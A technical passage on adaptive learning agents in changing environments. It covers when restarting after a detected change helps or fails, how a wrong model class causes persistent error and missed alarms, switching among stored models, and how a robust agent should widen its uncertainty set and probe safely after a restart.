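A restart discards the agent's estimates but keeps its model class, so the agent in the braking example still fits a straight line to a curve after each restart. If it restarts every 100 tests, each new interval for the distance at top speed covers the truth at first but typically excludes it for the last 54 tests. Restarting every 40 tests would usually prevent this, but only because the interval would never become narrower than about ±0.27.

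A restart during a month of slow driving can make the estimate for top speed worse. Each later change in driving speed may trigger another restart, even though the brakes never change.

Shorter blocks reduce the error from drift, as in the method of Hu and colleagues, but they do not reduce a fixed error in the model class. If that error causes a loss of √d·ε per round, the total over T rounds is √d·ε·T however often the agent restarts, and each restart adds further loss while the agent relearns.

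The detector can also miss changes when the model is wrong. Suppose a linear bandit has 500 arms and 50 features, and DAL probes 50 arms. If one of the other arms departs from the linear model, its reward can change without affecting the rewards of the probed arms.

The agent needs a better model class or, if conditions recur, several models. Nonaka and colleagues describe an earlier method, RL-CD, that switches to whichever stored model suits the current conditions and builds a new one when necessary. A vehicle could then reuse its dry-road estimates after rain instead of relearning them.

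### The uncertainty set after a restart

The initial uncertainty set is the safest choice after a restart, as it is after a contradiction, provided it contains every process that might occur. A robust robot that had narrowed the shortcut's reward to 6–7 would return to its original range of 2–9 and therefore take the main road again.

If the robot knows that the reward cannot have changed by more than 1.5, it can use a partial restart and widen its range to 4.5–8.5. It has to lower the bottom of the range as well as raise the top, whereas RestartQ-UCB only needs to raise its optimistic values. This narrower range is guaranteed to contain the current reward only if the old range contained the old reward and the limit on the change is correct. If the reward has fallen to 3, the new range still excludes it. When the alarm might come from a wrong model, widening the parameter range may not be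 enough, and the agent also has to allow for errors in the model's predictions.

The agent can then narrow the set using data collected after the alarm. Data from shortly before the alarm may also come from the new process, but the agent would be selecting them because they looked unusual, which could make an ordinary confidence interval misleading. Each restart adds another chance of failure, so the agent has to divide its permitted failure probability among the restarts, as a change detector can divide its own among its confidence sequences.

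A wider range makes a robust agent avoid the shortcut, so the agent also needs to probe after the restart. Random probing could be dangerous, so it should try only actions that are safe for every model in the widened set or that have a reliable backup. It should keep the initial range for any action it cannot safely probe, unless it has reliable information about that action from other data.

The detector may react late or miss a change, so until it raises an alarm, a planner that depends on coverage must also allow for the largest change that could have occurred since its last probe.
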